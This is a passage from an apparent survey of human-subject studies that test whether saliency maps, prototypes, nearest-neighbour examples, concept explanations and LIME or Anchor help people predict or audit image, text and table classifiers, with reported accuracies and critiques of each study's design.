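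SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM refine the plain gradient. Gradient × input is a minor variation that multiplies the plain gradient by the pixel's brightness. Occlusion is simple in a different way, because it needs no access to the inside of the network. The program covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how far the score falls. In the example, covering a lowers the score by 5, and covering b by 1.

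### Predicting a classifier from maps of similar pictures

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested whether saliency maps help people predict what a network will detect in photographs. For each of 14 new photographs, 64 participants with technical backgrounds predicted whether the network would detect a particular animal, which was a cat in half the photographs and a horse in the other half. Before each prediction, they could study 12 similar photographs with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms.

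Half the participants also saw a saliency map beside each of the 12 examples, but nobody saw a map for the new photograph. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score among the units of the last layer and passes the shares backward, layer by layer, to the pixels.

Participants were correct 60.7 percent of the time with saliency maps and 55.1 percent without them (p = 0.045), a normalized gain of about 0.12. They were no more confident with maps. Some participants also saw the network's numerical scores for the examples, which made no significant difference.

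Both groups scored below the 71 percent they would have gotten by always answering "yes", because the network detected the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, counting false alarms.

The published figures suggest that the maps did more than make people say "yes" more often. With maps, people correctly predicted 43.8 percent of the network's misses and 49.2 percent of its false alarms. Combined with the averages for all participants, these figures imply that people without maps predicted about 30 percent of the misses and 45 percent of the false alarms, and that maps made almost no difference for correct detections. Most of the gain came from the misses, where the right answer was "no". However, only four of the photographs were misses, and Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design does not support conclusions about each type of outcome.

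The maps had a much larger effect on what people believed about the network. When participants listed the features they thought it was sensitive to, 84 percent of the answers from the group with maps were things a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, compared with 55 percent in the group without maps. People without maps more often mentioned color and background. The researchers did not establish which features the network used, so it is unclear whether the maps made people's beliefs more accurate. The researchers suspect that maps lead people to neglect properties of the whole picture, such as contrast and lighting, because a heatmap cannot mark them.

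### Why a sham map is the stricter control

Any heatmap that highlighted ears and legs might have changed people's answers in the same way, even one drawn without using the network. A map also gives people a reason to look at each picture longer. A sham map gives them the same reason but contains no information about the network, so a study can show that the information helped only if people do better with real maps than with sham maps. But a sham can lower people's scores, as the sham messages in the chess experiment may have done, so a good study also has a group with no map.

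Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, show how much difference a sham control can make. They tested feature attributions for tabular data, displayed as bar charts instead of heatmaps. In each of ten trials, participants saw charts for two models that predict Airbnb listing prices and chose the one they expected to be more accurate. The correct choice was the model trained on listings from New York, where the test took place. The other was trained on listings from Los Angeles.

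The 796 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each saw one of four kinds of chart. Two kinds showed the weights of simple linear models, ridge and lasso regression. The third came from SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the features. The fourth was a sham chart that showed random numbers.

| Chart | Correct with 19 features | Correct with 27 features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
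| Random numbers (sham) | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

People shown random charts were correct 60 percent of the time in the trials with 27 features, where guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants ignored the instructions and chose the model with the smaller error on the screen. That strategy gives the right answer in six of the ten trials with 27 features and in five of the ten with 19.

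SHAP leads guessing by 19.5 points on the larger set, but it leads the sham charts by 9.3. Lasso weights seem slightly better than guessing overall, but the random numbers did just as well. The comparison between the real charts is less clear, because each kind described a different type of model. The task also asked people to pick the better model, which they could do without being able to predict either model's output.

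### Three tasks and six kinds of map

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, compared saliency maps for images with both no map and a sham map. Their sham highlighted the most eye-catching regions of the picture, which a program found without using the classifier. Participants predicted a classifier's output in one of three tasks:

- **Husky or wolf:** the classifier had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
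- **Leaves:** the classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. It seems to have relied on fine details such as veins and edges.
- **Foxes:** the classifier often confused red foxes with kit foxes, and people had to work out when it would do so.

Each participant went through three rounds. In each, they studied five pictures with the classifier's outputs and, depending on their group, a map for each picture. They then predicted the output for seven new pictures without maps. The five examples stayed available, so people did not have to memorize them. For the huskies and foxes, the researchers balanced the pictures so that the classifier was wrong on half of them.

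The researchers recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and kept about 240 per task after screening, or 30 in each group. Averaged over the three rounds, their accuracy was:

| Map during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Sham map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
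| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Maps helped with the huskies and wolves. Grad-CAM removed more than half of the errors people made without a map (a normalized gain of 0.54), and occlusion and SmoothGrad were also significantly better than no map. After five examples, people with Grad-CAM were correct 78 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for people without maps.

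On the leaves, people did significantly better with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients than with no map. The gains were smaller, at 8 to 10 points, partly because people did fairly well without a map.

None of the saliency maps helped people with the foxes. With 30 people per group, the study could have missed a gain of a few points, but five of the six map groups scored lower than the group with no map, so there is little sign of a missed benefit.

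The sham maps rule out extra attention as the main reason for the gains. They lowered accuracy by 3 points for the huskies and 4 for the foxes, and raised it by less than 2 for the leaves. Grad-CAM beat the sham by 24 points on the huskies, and the plain gradient beat it by 8 on the leaves. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, although the leaves do not fit that pattern. They report significance tests only against no map, so the size of each lead over the sham is less certain.

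### Did the refinements beat the plain gradient?

The refinements clearly beat the plain gradient only on the huskies, where Grad-CAM led it by 17 points, SmoothGrad by 8 and integrated gradients by 6. On the leaves, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient were practically tied, and Grad-CAM and integrated gradients were slightly behind. These comparisons are tentative as well, because the researchers did not report tests that compared the methods directly.

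Colin and colleagues suggest that each method suits features of a certain size. The husky classifier relied on the background, a large area that Grad-CAM and occlusion mark as a block. A plain gradient map breaks it into scattered specks, so people may not realize that the whole background matters. On the leaves, the specks matched the thin veins and edges, while the blocks were too coarse to single them out. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested separately.

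Only SmoothGrad did significantly better than no map on both tasks. In this study, it averaged the maps from 80 noisy copies of each image, so it needed about 80 times as many gradient calculations as the plain map. Most users can easily run these extra calculations, which take much less work than training an invertible network to make counterfactuals. Occlusion did about as well as SmoothGrad on the huskies and only 2 points worse on the leaves, and anyone who can run the classifier can use it.

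Scoring better on the usual software measures of correctness did not make a map more helpful. One common measure is how far the class score falls when the pixels that a map marks as important are removed. Some of the maps that did best on this measure were among the least useful to people for the husky and leaf images.

Other studies also found mixed results for the refinements. Müller reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found several in which the choice of method made no difference. But in one test, Grad-CAM helped people notice that a network relied on an artifact in the data, while people with integrated gradients did no better than chance. In a test with chess players, one kind of map improved their moves and two others made them worse.

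### Where and what

A saliency map shows which part of a picture matters to a classifier, but not which property of that part. If a map highlights a fox's ears, the classifier may be responding to their size, shape or fur color. Colin and colleagues propose that maps help when knowing the location is enough and fail when people also need to know the property.

The husky task fits this idea well. Once people see that the highlighted area lies outside the animal, they can notice the snow or grass in the background. The leaf task fits less well, because people who look at the veins still have to work out how they differ between the two families. Maps helped anyway, perhaps because the difference is visible to anyone who looks in the right place. In the fox task, knowing where to look was apparently not enough.

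To test the idea, the researchers cut out the regions each method marked as most important and used software to measure how similar they looked in the two classes. If the regions look alike, their location alone should not help people tell the classes apart. The similarity scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.31 for the huskies and wolves, from 0.28 to 0.44 for the leaves, and from 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes. Among the husky maps, the ranking by similarity was almost exactly the reverse of the ranking by accuracy.

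Colin and colleagues suggest that maps stop helping above a certain level of similarity. But integrated gradients on the leaves scored 0.411, higher than any method on the foxes, and still raised accuracy by 8 points. The researchers also chose the fox task, unlike the others, because the classifier made so many mistakes on it. Those mistakes may follow no rule that people could learn from 15 examples, whatever explanation they see.

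A later experiment counts against the idea that people failed on the foxes because the maps lacked information about properties. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) used the same three tasks to test a method that supplies this information. The method finds concepts by matrix factorization, shows cropped photographs in which each concept is strong, and marks where the concept occurs in the picture. Accuracy rose to 94.5 percent on the huskies, where location had already helped most, and to 86.1 percent on the leaves. On the foxes it was 52.2 percent, 8 points lower than with no explanation. In the 2025 VisionLogic study, no concept method beat the baseline on two kinds of fox either. Current concept methods may be too coarse to show what separates two similar animals, but the results would fit equally well if the classifier's mistakes were hard to learn.

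More evidence supports the claim that maps help when location is enough. Of the 47 studies in Müller's review that compared maps with no explanation, 55 percent found a benefit in at least one comparison, 30 percent found harm and 70 percent found no effect, with some studies counted in more than one group. The benefits were most consistent when people had to find a bias or a bug. Maps did not help people understand why a network confused similar classes, but two of the three studies behind that conclusion, by Colin and colleagues and by Fel and colleagues, share the same fox results for saliency maps.

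Even for questions about location, a saliency map does not guarantee the right answer. Müller cites a 2018 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people with saliency maps sometimes could not tell whether a network relied on the picture or on its caption. Studies that asked which parts of an image affected a network's performance also had mixed results. In the artifact test, maps were better at helping people recognize that the network relied on an artifact than that it did not.

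Telling people what a network responds to may not be enough either. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants judged networks from concept-based explanations. Some explanations indicated that the network had used the background of a scene in its decision. Using the background can make a network more robust, but this information seemed to make no difference to participants' judgments.

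Some other recent studies of saliency maps measure opinions instead of understanding. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether plain gradient maps gave them enough information and made them trust the network. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the relevant parts of a painting and then ranked seven kinds of map by how well they matched. A map can rank high by highlighting what people consider important, even if the network relies on something else.

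## Prototypes, examples and concepts against saliency maps

Saliency maps mark the region of a picture that matters, but not which property of that region matters. Newer methods try to show the property through similar parts of other pictures, whole pictures that resemble the one being classified, or concepts such as "yellow beak". If they succeed, people should understand a network better with them than with a saliency map. How hard the map is to beat varies. In experiments by Colin and colleagues, the saliency method Grad-CAM helped people greatly with huskies but not at all with foxes.

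### How a prototype network decides

Most explanation methods analyze a network after training. A prototype network has the explanation built in, because it classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with prototypes, which are small patches of training pictures.

One such network, ProtoPNet, searches a new picture for the region most similar to each prototype j and gives the match a similarity score sⱼ. It then multiplies each score by a learned weight wⱼ and adds up the results for each class:

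class score = Σ wⱼsⱼ

Suppose the class "cardinal" had only two prototypes, a red crest with a weight of 1.2 and a black face with a weight of 0.8. If the best matches in a new photograph score 3.0 and 1.5, the class's total is 1.2 × 3.0 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 4.8. The network predicts the class with the highest total. A version for 200 bird species has ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all.

ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each step, it checks whether any part of the picture is similar enough to one prototype. The result determines which prototype it checks next, until it reaches a species. The bird version has 511 decision points and takes up to ten steps per picture.

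Both networks use these comparisons to classify, so their explanations have a better claim to correctness than most. But they compare activations rather than visible patterns, so the network can treat two patches as similar even when they look unrelated to a person.

### Heatmaps and prototypes on bird photographs

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) compared both prototype networks with two kinds of heatmap. One was Grad-CAM, applied to an ordinary network. The other displayed the regional scores from BagNet, a network that scores small regions of a picture separately and predicts the class with the highest total. The researchers ran 19 studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 50 participants each, 950 people in all.

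In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and chose the correct one. The researchers hid the species names so that participants could not rely on what they knew about birds. A group without explanations would have had no basis for answering, so the researchers compared the results with random guessing, which is right 50 percent of the time in the agreement task and 25 percent in the distinction task. For the two types of heatmap, participants also chose which of the four predictions they thought the network had made.

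| Bird photographs | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Accepted a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Chose the correct class (network right) | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Chose the correct class (network wrong) | 26.4% | 32.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Identified the network's output (network right) | 69.2% | 50.4% | not tested | not tested |
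| Identified the network's output (network wrong) | 53.6% | 30.0% | not tested | not tested |

In the distinction task, when the network was right, people scored 17 points higher with Grad-CAM than with ProtoPNet (p ≈ 0.01 by a rough test based on the published spreads). In the agreement task, however, people with Grad-CAM accepted wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones, a gap of 5 points. With ProtoPNet, the gap was 20 points, mainly because people rejected more of the wrong predictions (p ≈ 0.03 by the same test).

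The distinction task also doesn't compare the methods on equal terms, because each explains a different network with a different display. Pilot participants found the full ProtoTree explanation overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues showed the network's path through the tree and left only the last two decisions to the participant. The four remaining species share every earlier decision, which may make them harder to tell apart than the four options in the Grad-CAM test. For ProtoPNet, the researchers showed the matching patches and left out most of the scores and weights. Even so, the ProtoPNet studies took participants 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as the Grad-CAM studies.

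People can choose the correct species without understanding the network, so the closest measure of understanding in these studies is whether they could identify the network's output, especially when it was wrong. People with Grad-CAM did so 54 percent of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. BagNet always predicts the class whose map has the most positive evidence, which should have made its output easy to identify, but people apparently could not see which map that was. Participants made these choices while looking at explanations of the same picture, so even a high score would not show that they could predict the output for a new picture. There is no equivalent result for either prototype network.

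### Whether people see the same similarity

Prototypes can explain a decision only if people see why the network scores two patches as similar. In *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues tested this by asking participants to rate how similar the matched patches were. For ProtoTree, there was almost no correlation (0.06) between these ratings and the network's scores. The paper shows a bird that ProtoTree matched to several prototypes with scores between 0.960 and 0.993, although the patches look quite different to a person.

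The evidence for ProtoPNet is weaker. The rank correlations were −0.25 (p = 0.49) in one task and −0.52 (p = 0.12) in the other, and neither was significant. Kim and colleagues treat a negative correlation as agreement, presumably because rank 1 is the network's closest match. The p-values are consistent with only about ten data points, so the test could easily have missed moderate agreement.

Confusion about decision trees does not explain the poor results with ProtoTree, since participants answered 86.5 percent of questions about a simple example tree correctly. When they looked for the first step they disagreed with in ProtoTree's explanation, their accuracy was 52.8 percent, not significantly better than guessing.

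*HIVE* inspired similar tests of later prototype methods. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) separates three things a person must understand: what a prototype shows, why it matches a region of the new picture, and how the matches lead to the decision. *DisParQ* (2026) tests the second. Its 120 participants saw a prototype and a new picture with four marked regions, and picked the region they thought the network matched to the prototype, or answered "none." They were right 69 percent of the time with DisParQ, and 60 and 52 percent with two rival methods. Guessing would be right at most 25 percent of the time. People can therefore learn to anticipate some matches, but a 2025 survey, *This looks like what?*, still describes the gap between what looks similar to people and what the network scores as similar as unresolved.

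Other tests stay closer to the original tasks. In *EPIC* (2025), which adds prototypes to a network that is already trained, participants saw explanations for the network's two leading classes and had to choose the correct one. They did significantly better than guessing. The paper lists ProtoPNet at 51.5 percent on birds, which is not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.288). These results suggest that prototypes have improved since 2022, but the comparisons are with guessing or between prototype methods. The Grad-CAM result in *HIVE* remains a harder baseline to beat.

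### Nearest neighbors against heatmaps

Showing similar training pictures is much simpler than building a prototype network. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, used a nearest-neighbor display that works with any trained classifier. The program describes each picture by its activations φ in the last convolutional layer and measures the distance between a new picture x and a training picture t:

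distance = ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖

It then shows the three closest training pictures from the predicted class. If the classifier labels a bird a lorikeet, for example, the user sees the three training pictures of lorikeets closest to it. The classifier does not use these pictures to make its prediction, so unlike prototypes, they do not show how it reached that prediction.

The main study had 320 lay participants. Before each question, everyone saw three random examples of the predicted class. They then saw a picture, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. One group got no explanation. Each of the other groups saw either the three neighbors, a Grad-CAM map, a map from a method called Extremal Perturbation, or a sham map that highlighted the most prominent object without using the classifier. Extremal Perturbation searches for the small set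 of pixels that best preserves the classifier's confidence in the label. Because every group saw random examples, any advantage of the neighbors comes from choosing similar pictures.

| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Sham map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
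| Three nearest neighbors | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with neighbors than with Grad-CAM or the sham map. But Grad-CAM was a weak baseline here, since people did about as well with the sham map or no map as with Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with either neighbors or Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation.

Most of the labels in this test were wrong. The researchers used equal numbers of correctly classified pictures, misclassified pictures and adversarial pictures, which they had altered slightly to fool the classifier. A person who rejected every label would have scored about 67 percent, more than any group scored on the dog pictures.

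The ranking changes when the researchers leave out the adversarial pictures and weight the rest by how often each type occurs in the dataset. Neighbors then come first on dogs with 82.9 percent, slightly ahead of the 81.1 percent that the classifier achieves alone when a program accepts or rejects its labels by confidence score. On adversarial dogs, the neighbors often come from a breed almost identical to the true one, such as a mountain dog for a Gordon setter, which leads people to accept the wrong label.

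Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers on ImageNet. The six who used neighbors averaged 76.7 percent and the five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0 percent. Nguyen and colleagues call the neighbors significantly more useful, but a rough test that allows for differences between people gives p ≈ 0.09.

All these scores measure joint performance, not understanding of the classifier. Someone who knows that lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern can reject the label "lorikeet" for a plain green bird without any idea of how the classifier works. The neighbors help by showing what the predicted class looks like. A person could also know exactly which features the classifier uses and still be unable to say whether a dog is a Gordon setter. The study shows that similar examples can be more useful than a heatmap for checking a label, but its participants did not have to predict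 what the classifier would do.

### Concepts combined with maps

CRAFT, the method that shows both a concept and its location, has the strongest result against a saliency map. The table compares the scores Fel and colleagues reported for CRAFT with those of the best of the six saliency maps on each task. It also includes two explanations that show concepts without their locations.

| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
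|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Best saliency map | 82.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| ACE, an older concept method | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, concepts and their locations | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

On the huskies, where Grad-CAM was already a strong baseline, people made about two thirds fewer errors with CRAFT than with Grad-CAM. On the leaves, CRAFT was only 1 point ahead of SmoothGrad, and it did not help with the foxes.

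Most of the advantage on the huskies came from showing where the concepts were. The version without locations was 2 points better than Grad-CAM, and adding locations raised accuracy by another 10 points. ACE, which also shows concepts without locations, did worse than Grad-CAM on all three tasks. So concepts alone don't replace a good map, and people seem to benefit most from seeing concepts and their locations together.

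The method is also meant to ensure that the concepts affect the classifier's output. It changes the strengths of all the concepts at random, records how the output varies, and calculates how much of that variation would remain if all but one concept were held fixed. A concept that the classifier doesn't use gets a value near zero, even if it looks sensible to a person.

The saliency scores in this comparison are identical to those Colin and colleagues published in 2021, so Fel and colleagues apparently recruited new participants only for the concept methods. Differences between the two groups of participants could have affected the result, but they are unlikely to explain a 12-point lead.

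### Finding a known flaw

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) also combines concepts with locations. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, built it on LRP, the method that passes shares of the output backward through the network. If zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributes to the input zⱼ of a unit j in the next layer, LRP gives unit i the relevance:

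Rᵢ = Σ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

CRP uses the same formula but passes back only the relevance of a chosen channel. Suppose a channel for fur has a relevance of 6 and one for eyes has a relevance of 2, and unit i supplies half of the fur channel's input and a quarter of the eye channel's. LRP gives unit i a relevance of 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5. CRP gives it 3 for fur and 0.5 for eyes, so each channel can have its own map. Next to each map, the display shows pictures in which that channel contributed most to the output.

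The researchers trained one network to rely on a black border around pictures and another to ignore it. Participants saw explanations of pictures with the border and judged whether the border had influenced the output. Each of five groups of 25 people used a different explanation method.

| Explanation | Recognized that the border mattered | Recognized that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
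| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People were significantly more accurate with CRP than with any of the four saliency methods (Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LRP and SHAP). Grad-CAM was moderately effective for this task, helping people notice the border's influence but not rule it out. People who used integrated gradients did no better than guessing, yet they were the most confident. People rated CRP the least clear.

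The study tests bias discovery with a single attribute, and Achtibat and colleagues told participants in advance what to look for. They acknowledge that this may have affected the result. The study also does not separate the effect of the maps from that of the example pictures, because no group saw only the pictures. If a channel responds to borders, a row of pictures with black borders could reveal this without any map.

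*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which knowing what to look for mattered. The 200 participants rated their willingness to recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. Some classifiers were normal, and others relied on a misleading signal that the researchers had planted in the training pictures. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, the importance of named concepts as measured by TCAV, the training pictures that most influenced the output, or only the output.

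When people did not know about the possible flaw, none of the explanations led them to reject the flawed classifier conclusively. When they did know, only the group shown concepts rejected it, with a median rating of 2, compared with 3 for SmoothGrad and 4 for no explanation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that concepts can help people detect a visible flaw if they know about it beforehand.

Among people who knew about the possible flaw, the normal classifier's median rating was also lower with concepts (3) than with SmoothGrad (4), which weakens this advantage. Both groups rated the flawed classifier one point below the normal one, so the concept group may just have been more suspicious in general. A recommendation also depends on how serious people think a flaw is, so it measures understanding less directly than a prediction or a question about what the classifier uses.

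### Tests of recognition

ConEx, a 2026 method by Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, in *ConEx*, also promises to show both what a classifier responds to and where. A language model proposes visible attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and another program finds them in pictures. ConEx represents an attribute by the average activations of 100 segments that show it, minus the average of 100 segments that show other attributes. To measure how much the attribute matters in a particular picture, it blacks out the corresponding region and calculates the relative drop in the classifier's confidence:

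weight = (p_before − p_after) / p_before

If the confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the attribute gets a weight of 0.25. ConEx combines these weights with LRP to produce a single map, which can also show each concept separately.

Elisha and colleagues report that ConEx outperforms existing saliency and concept methods and is easier for people to understand. They base these claims on separate comparisons. In the human study, 58 participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five sets of example pictures. Participants also said which concepts they could recognize and described them in a word or two.

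| | ConEx | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the highlighted concept | 72.1% | 58.5% | 34.3% |
| Concepts people could recognize | 70.5% | 49.5% | 62.3% |

ACE and MCD are concept methods, and no participants used a saliency map. Participants also didn't have to predict the classifier's output or say whether it relied on a concept. A person can match one yellow beak to others even if the classifier ignores beaks. The test also suits ConEx particularly well, because people are likely to recognize and name concepts that begin as short verbal descriptions.

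ConEx beat saliency maps only on software measures. For example, when a program revealed the most important pixels of ImageNet pictures first, ConEx scored 59.1 for a ResNet-50 and the best saliency method scored 58.0. Such a lead is weak evidence that ConEx helps people more. Nguyen and colleagues found that three common software measures of how well a map locates an object correlated at most weakly (0.22) with the accuracy of people who used the map, and Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relationship in their distinction task.

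Other recent studies also test whether people recognize a concept or find it convincing. In *FaCT* (2025), 38 people judged how interpretable concepts looked, with and without a map of the relevant regions. In *ProDG* (2026), participants rated prototypes and chose which of two explanations better matched a picture. One explanation was made from the classes the network favored and the other from random classes. People can make this choice by comparing what the pictures show, as they can when they match beaks. The husky task would be a more demanding test for these methods, because people must predict the classifier's output on new pictures and the method has to beat the 82.5 percent they achieved with Grad-CAM.

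## Word weights, rules and prototypes for text and tables

An explanation of a text or table model can name the words or columns that matter, whereas a heatmap only marks regions of a picture. There is little evidence that this makes text and table models easier to explain, although it would be expected to.

### Four explanations of one movie review

Hase and Bansal show how four methods explain the same output of their movie-review model, a positive rating for "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." Participants had to predict the model's rating of an altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events," which the model rated negative.

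**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method. For a review x, LIME makes each altered copy z by deleting random words. The sum g that it fits to the model's outputs f(z) consists of a baseline plus a weight for each word still present. LIME chooses these numbers by minimizing:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance, so copies close to the original count most. A cap keeps the word list short, and Hase and Bansal set it to five words.

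For the bittersweet review, the baseline was 0.91 and all five word weights were smaller than 0.04. The five words included the three that changed in the altered version, but without those three the sum would still be above 0.8. A person who trusted LIME would therefore have expected the model's prediction to stay positive.

**Anchor.** An Anchor explanation is an if-then rule based on words that almost guarantee the model's output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed it in *Anchors* because people can't easily tell which other inputs a LIME explanation applies to. In one of their examples, LIME gives "not" a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad", and a reader might wrongly apply that weight to "not good". Anchor starts with an empty rule and adds one word at a time. To test a rule, it keeps the rule's words, replaces others at random with similar ones, and accepts the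 rule if the output stays the same in at least 95 percent of the variants.

The rule for this review had a single condition: if the review contains "bittersweet", the output is positive. The altered version doesn't contain the word, so the rule doesn't apply and people have to guess.

The **decision-boundary path** method, which Hase and Bansal adapted from work on images, samples 10,000 variants of the review and picks the one that flips the model's output with the fewest edits. It then shows the edits one by one, with the model's margin between positive and negative after each. In this example, the path ended at "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events." People could see that these edits made the output negative, but not whether "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" would do the same.

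**Prototype model.** A network g turns the review into a list of numbers and compares it with stored prototypes p, 40 for each class. The score for a class is the similarity to its closest prototype:

class score = max exp(−‖g(x) − p‖²)

A squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 0.90, and a squared distance of 2 gives 0.14. The display shows the closest prototype and the words that contributed most to the match. For the bittersweet review, the closest prototype was a positive review of a first-time director's film, and no word contributed enough to appear. This method also replaces the original model's last layer, so it explains a slightly different network.

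After seeing explanations, participants gave the right answer 7 times out of 13, and no method improved on their earlier accuracy. Hase and Bansal chose this review as an example of failure. They also describe a success, with a review that begins "Pretty much sucks". LIME had attributed the positive output to the words "funny" and "moment", which both remained in the changed version. With LIME or prototypes, participants gave 5 of 6 correct answers, up from 3 of 6.

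### Early tests of LIME and Anchor

LIME's developers compared it with a simpler greedy baseline, which removes the most influential words one at a time until the output changes, then shows the removed words. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw explanations of two classifiers that sort messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and chose the classifier they thought would work better on new material. One classifier relied heavily on coincidental patterns in the data, such as the word "Posting" in message headers. People usually chose correctly with either method, and more often with LIME. The study had no group without explanations.

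In another test, 27 graduate students looked at ten outputs of a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Twelve mentioned snow as a feature the classifier might be using. After they saw LIME explanations of the same pictures, 25 did. The change is large, but no control group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations.

The 26 participants in the study that introduced Anchor were students with some training in machine learning. They predicted a model's outputs on two tables, one about people's income and one about whether released prisoners would be rearrested. They could answer "I don't know", and the researchers left those questions out when they calculated accuracy. A rough way to compare the methods on all questions is to assume that people would have guessed half of the skipped ones correctly.

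| Explanations seen | Income: correct (share answered) | Income: with guesses | Rearrest: correct (share answered) | Rearrest: with guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% (79.6%) | 54% | 83.1% (63.5%) | 71% |
| One from LIME | 68.3% (89.2%) | 66% | 98.1% (55.4%) | 77% |
| One Anchor rule | 100.0% (43.1%) | 72% | 97.8% (24.6%) | 62% |
| Two from LIME | 89.9% (78.5%) | 81% | 72.9% (63.1%) | 64% |
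| Two Anchor rules | 87.4% (62.3%) | 73% | 95.8% (45.4%) | 71% |

When guesses are included, Anchor no longer has a consistent lead. People with one rule did worse on the rearrest table than people with no explanation, and two LIME explanations were best on the income table. Rules still have a practical advantage, because people who used them mostly knew when to abstain. Rules were also faster to use. An income prediction took 13 seconds with one rule and 28.5 seconds with one LIME explanation.

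### Twenty overlapping comparisons

Hase and Bansal tested all four methods under their own, stricter rules, along with a composite that showed all four kinds of explanation together. Their 32 participants, undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, gave more than 2,100 responses. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants received explanations.

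| Method | Text | Tables | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 (p = 0.834) | +11.25 (p = 0.014) | +5.70 (p = 0.197) | +5.25 (p = 0.309) |
| Anchor | +1.71 (p = 0.704) | +5.01 (p = 0.234) | +0.86 (p = 0.869) | +5.66 (p = 0.140) |
| Prototypes | +3.68 (p = 0.421) | +1.68 (p = 0.711) | −2.64 (p = 0.566) | +9.53 (p = 0.032) |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 (p = 0.756) | +5.27 (p = 0.271) | −0.92 (p = 0.876) | +2.48 (p = 0.667) |
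| Composite | +3.80 (p = 0.486) | +0.33 (p = 0.952) | −2.07 (p = 0.618) | +7.36 (p = 0.122) |

Two results are significant at the 5 percent level: LIME on tables, and prototypes in counterfactual simulation. The composite, which gives people several kinds of explanation, shows no clear gain anywhere.

The 20 comparisons use each response twice, because the first two columns group the responses by data type and the last two group the same responses by task. LIME's 11.25 points are therefore an average over both tasks. Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME improved both forward and counterfactual simulation on tables, but they do not report separate table results for each task.

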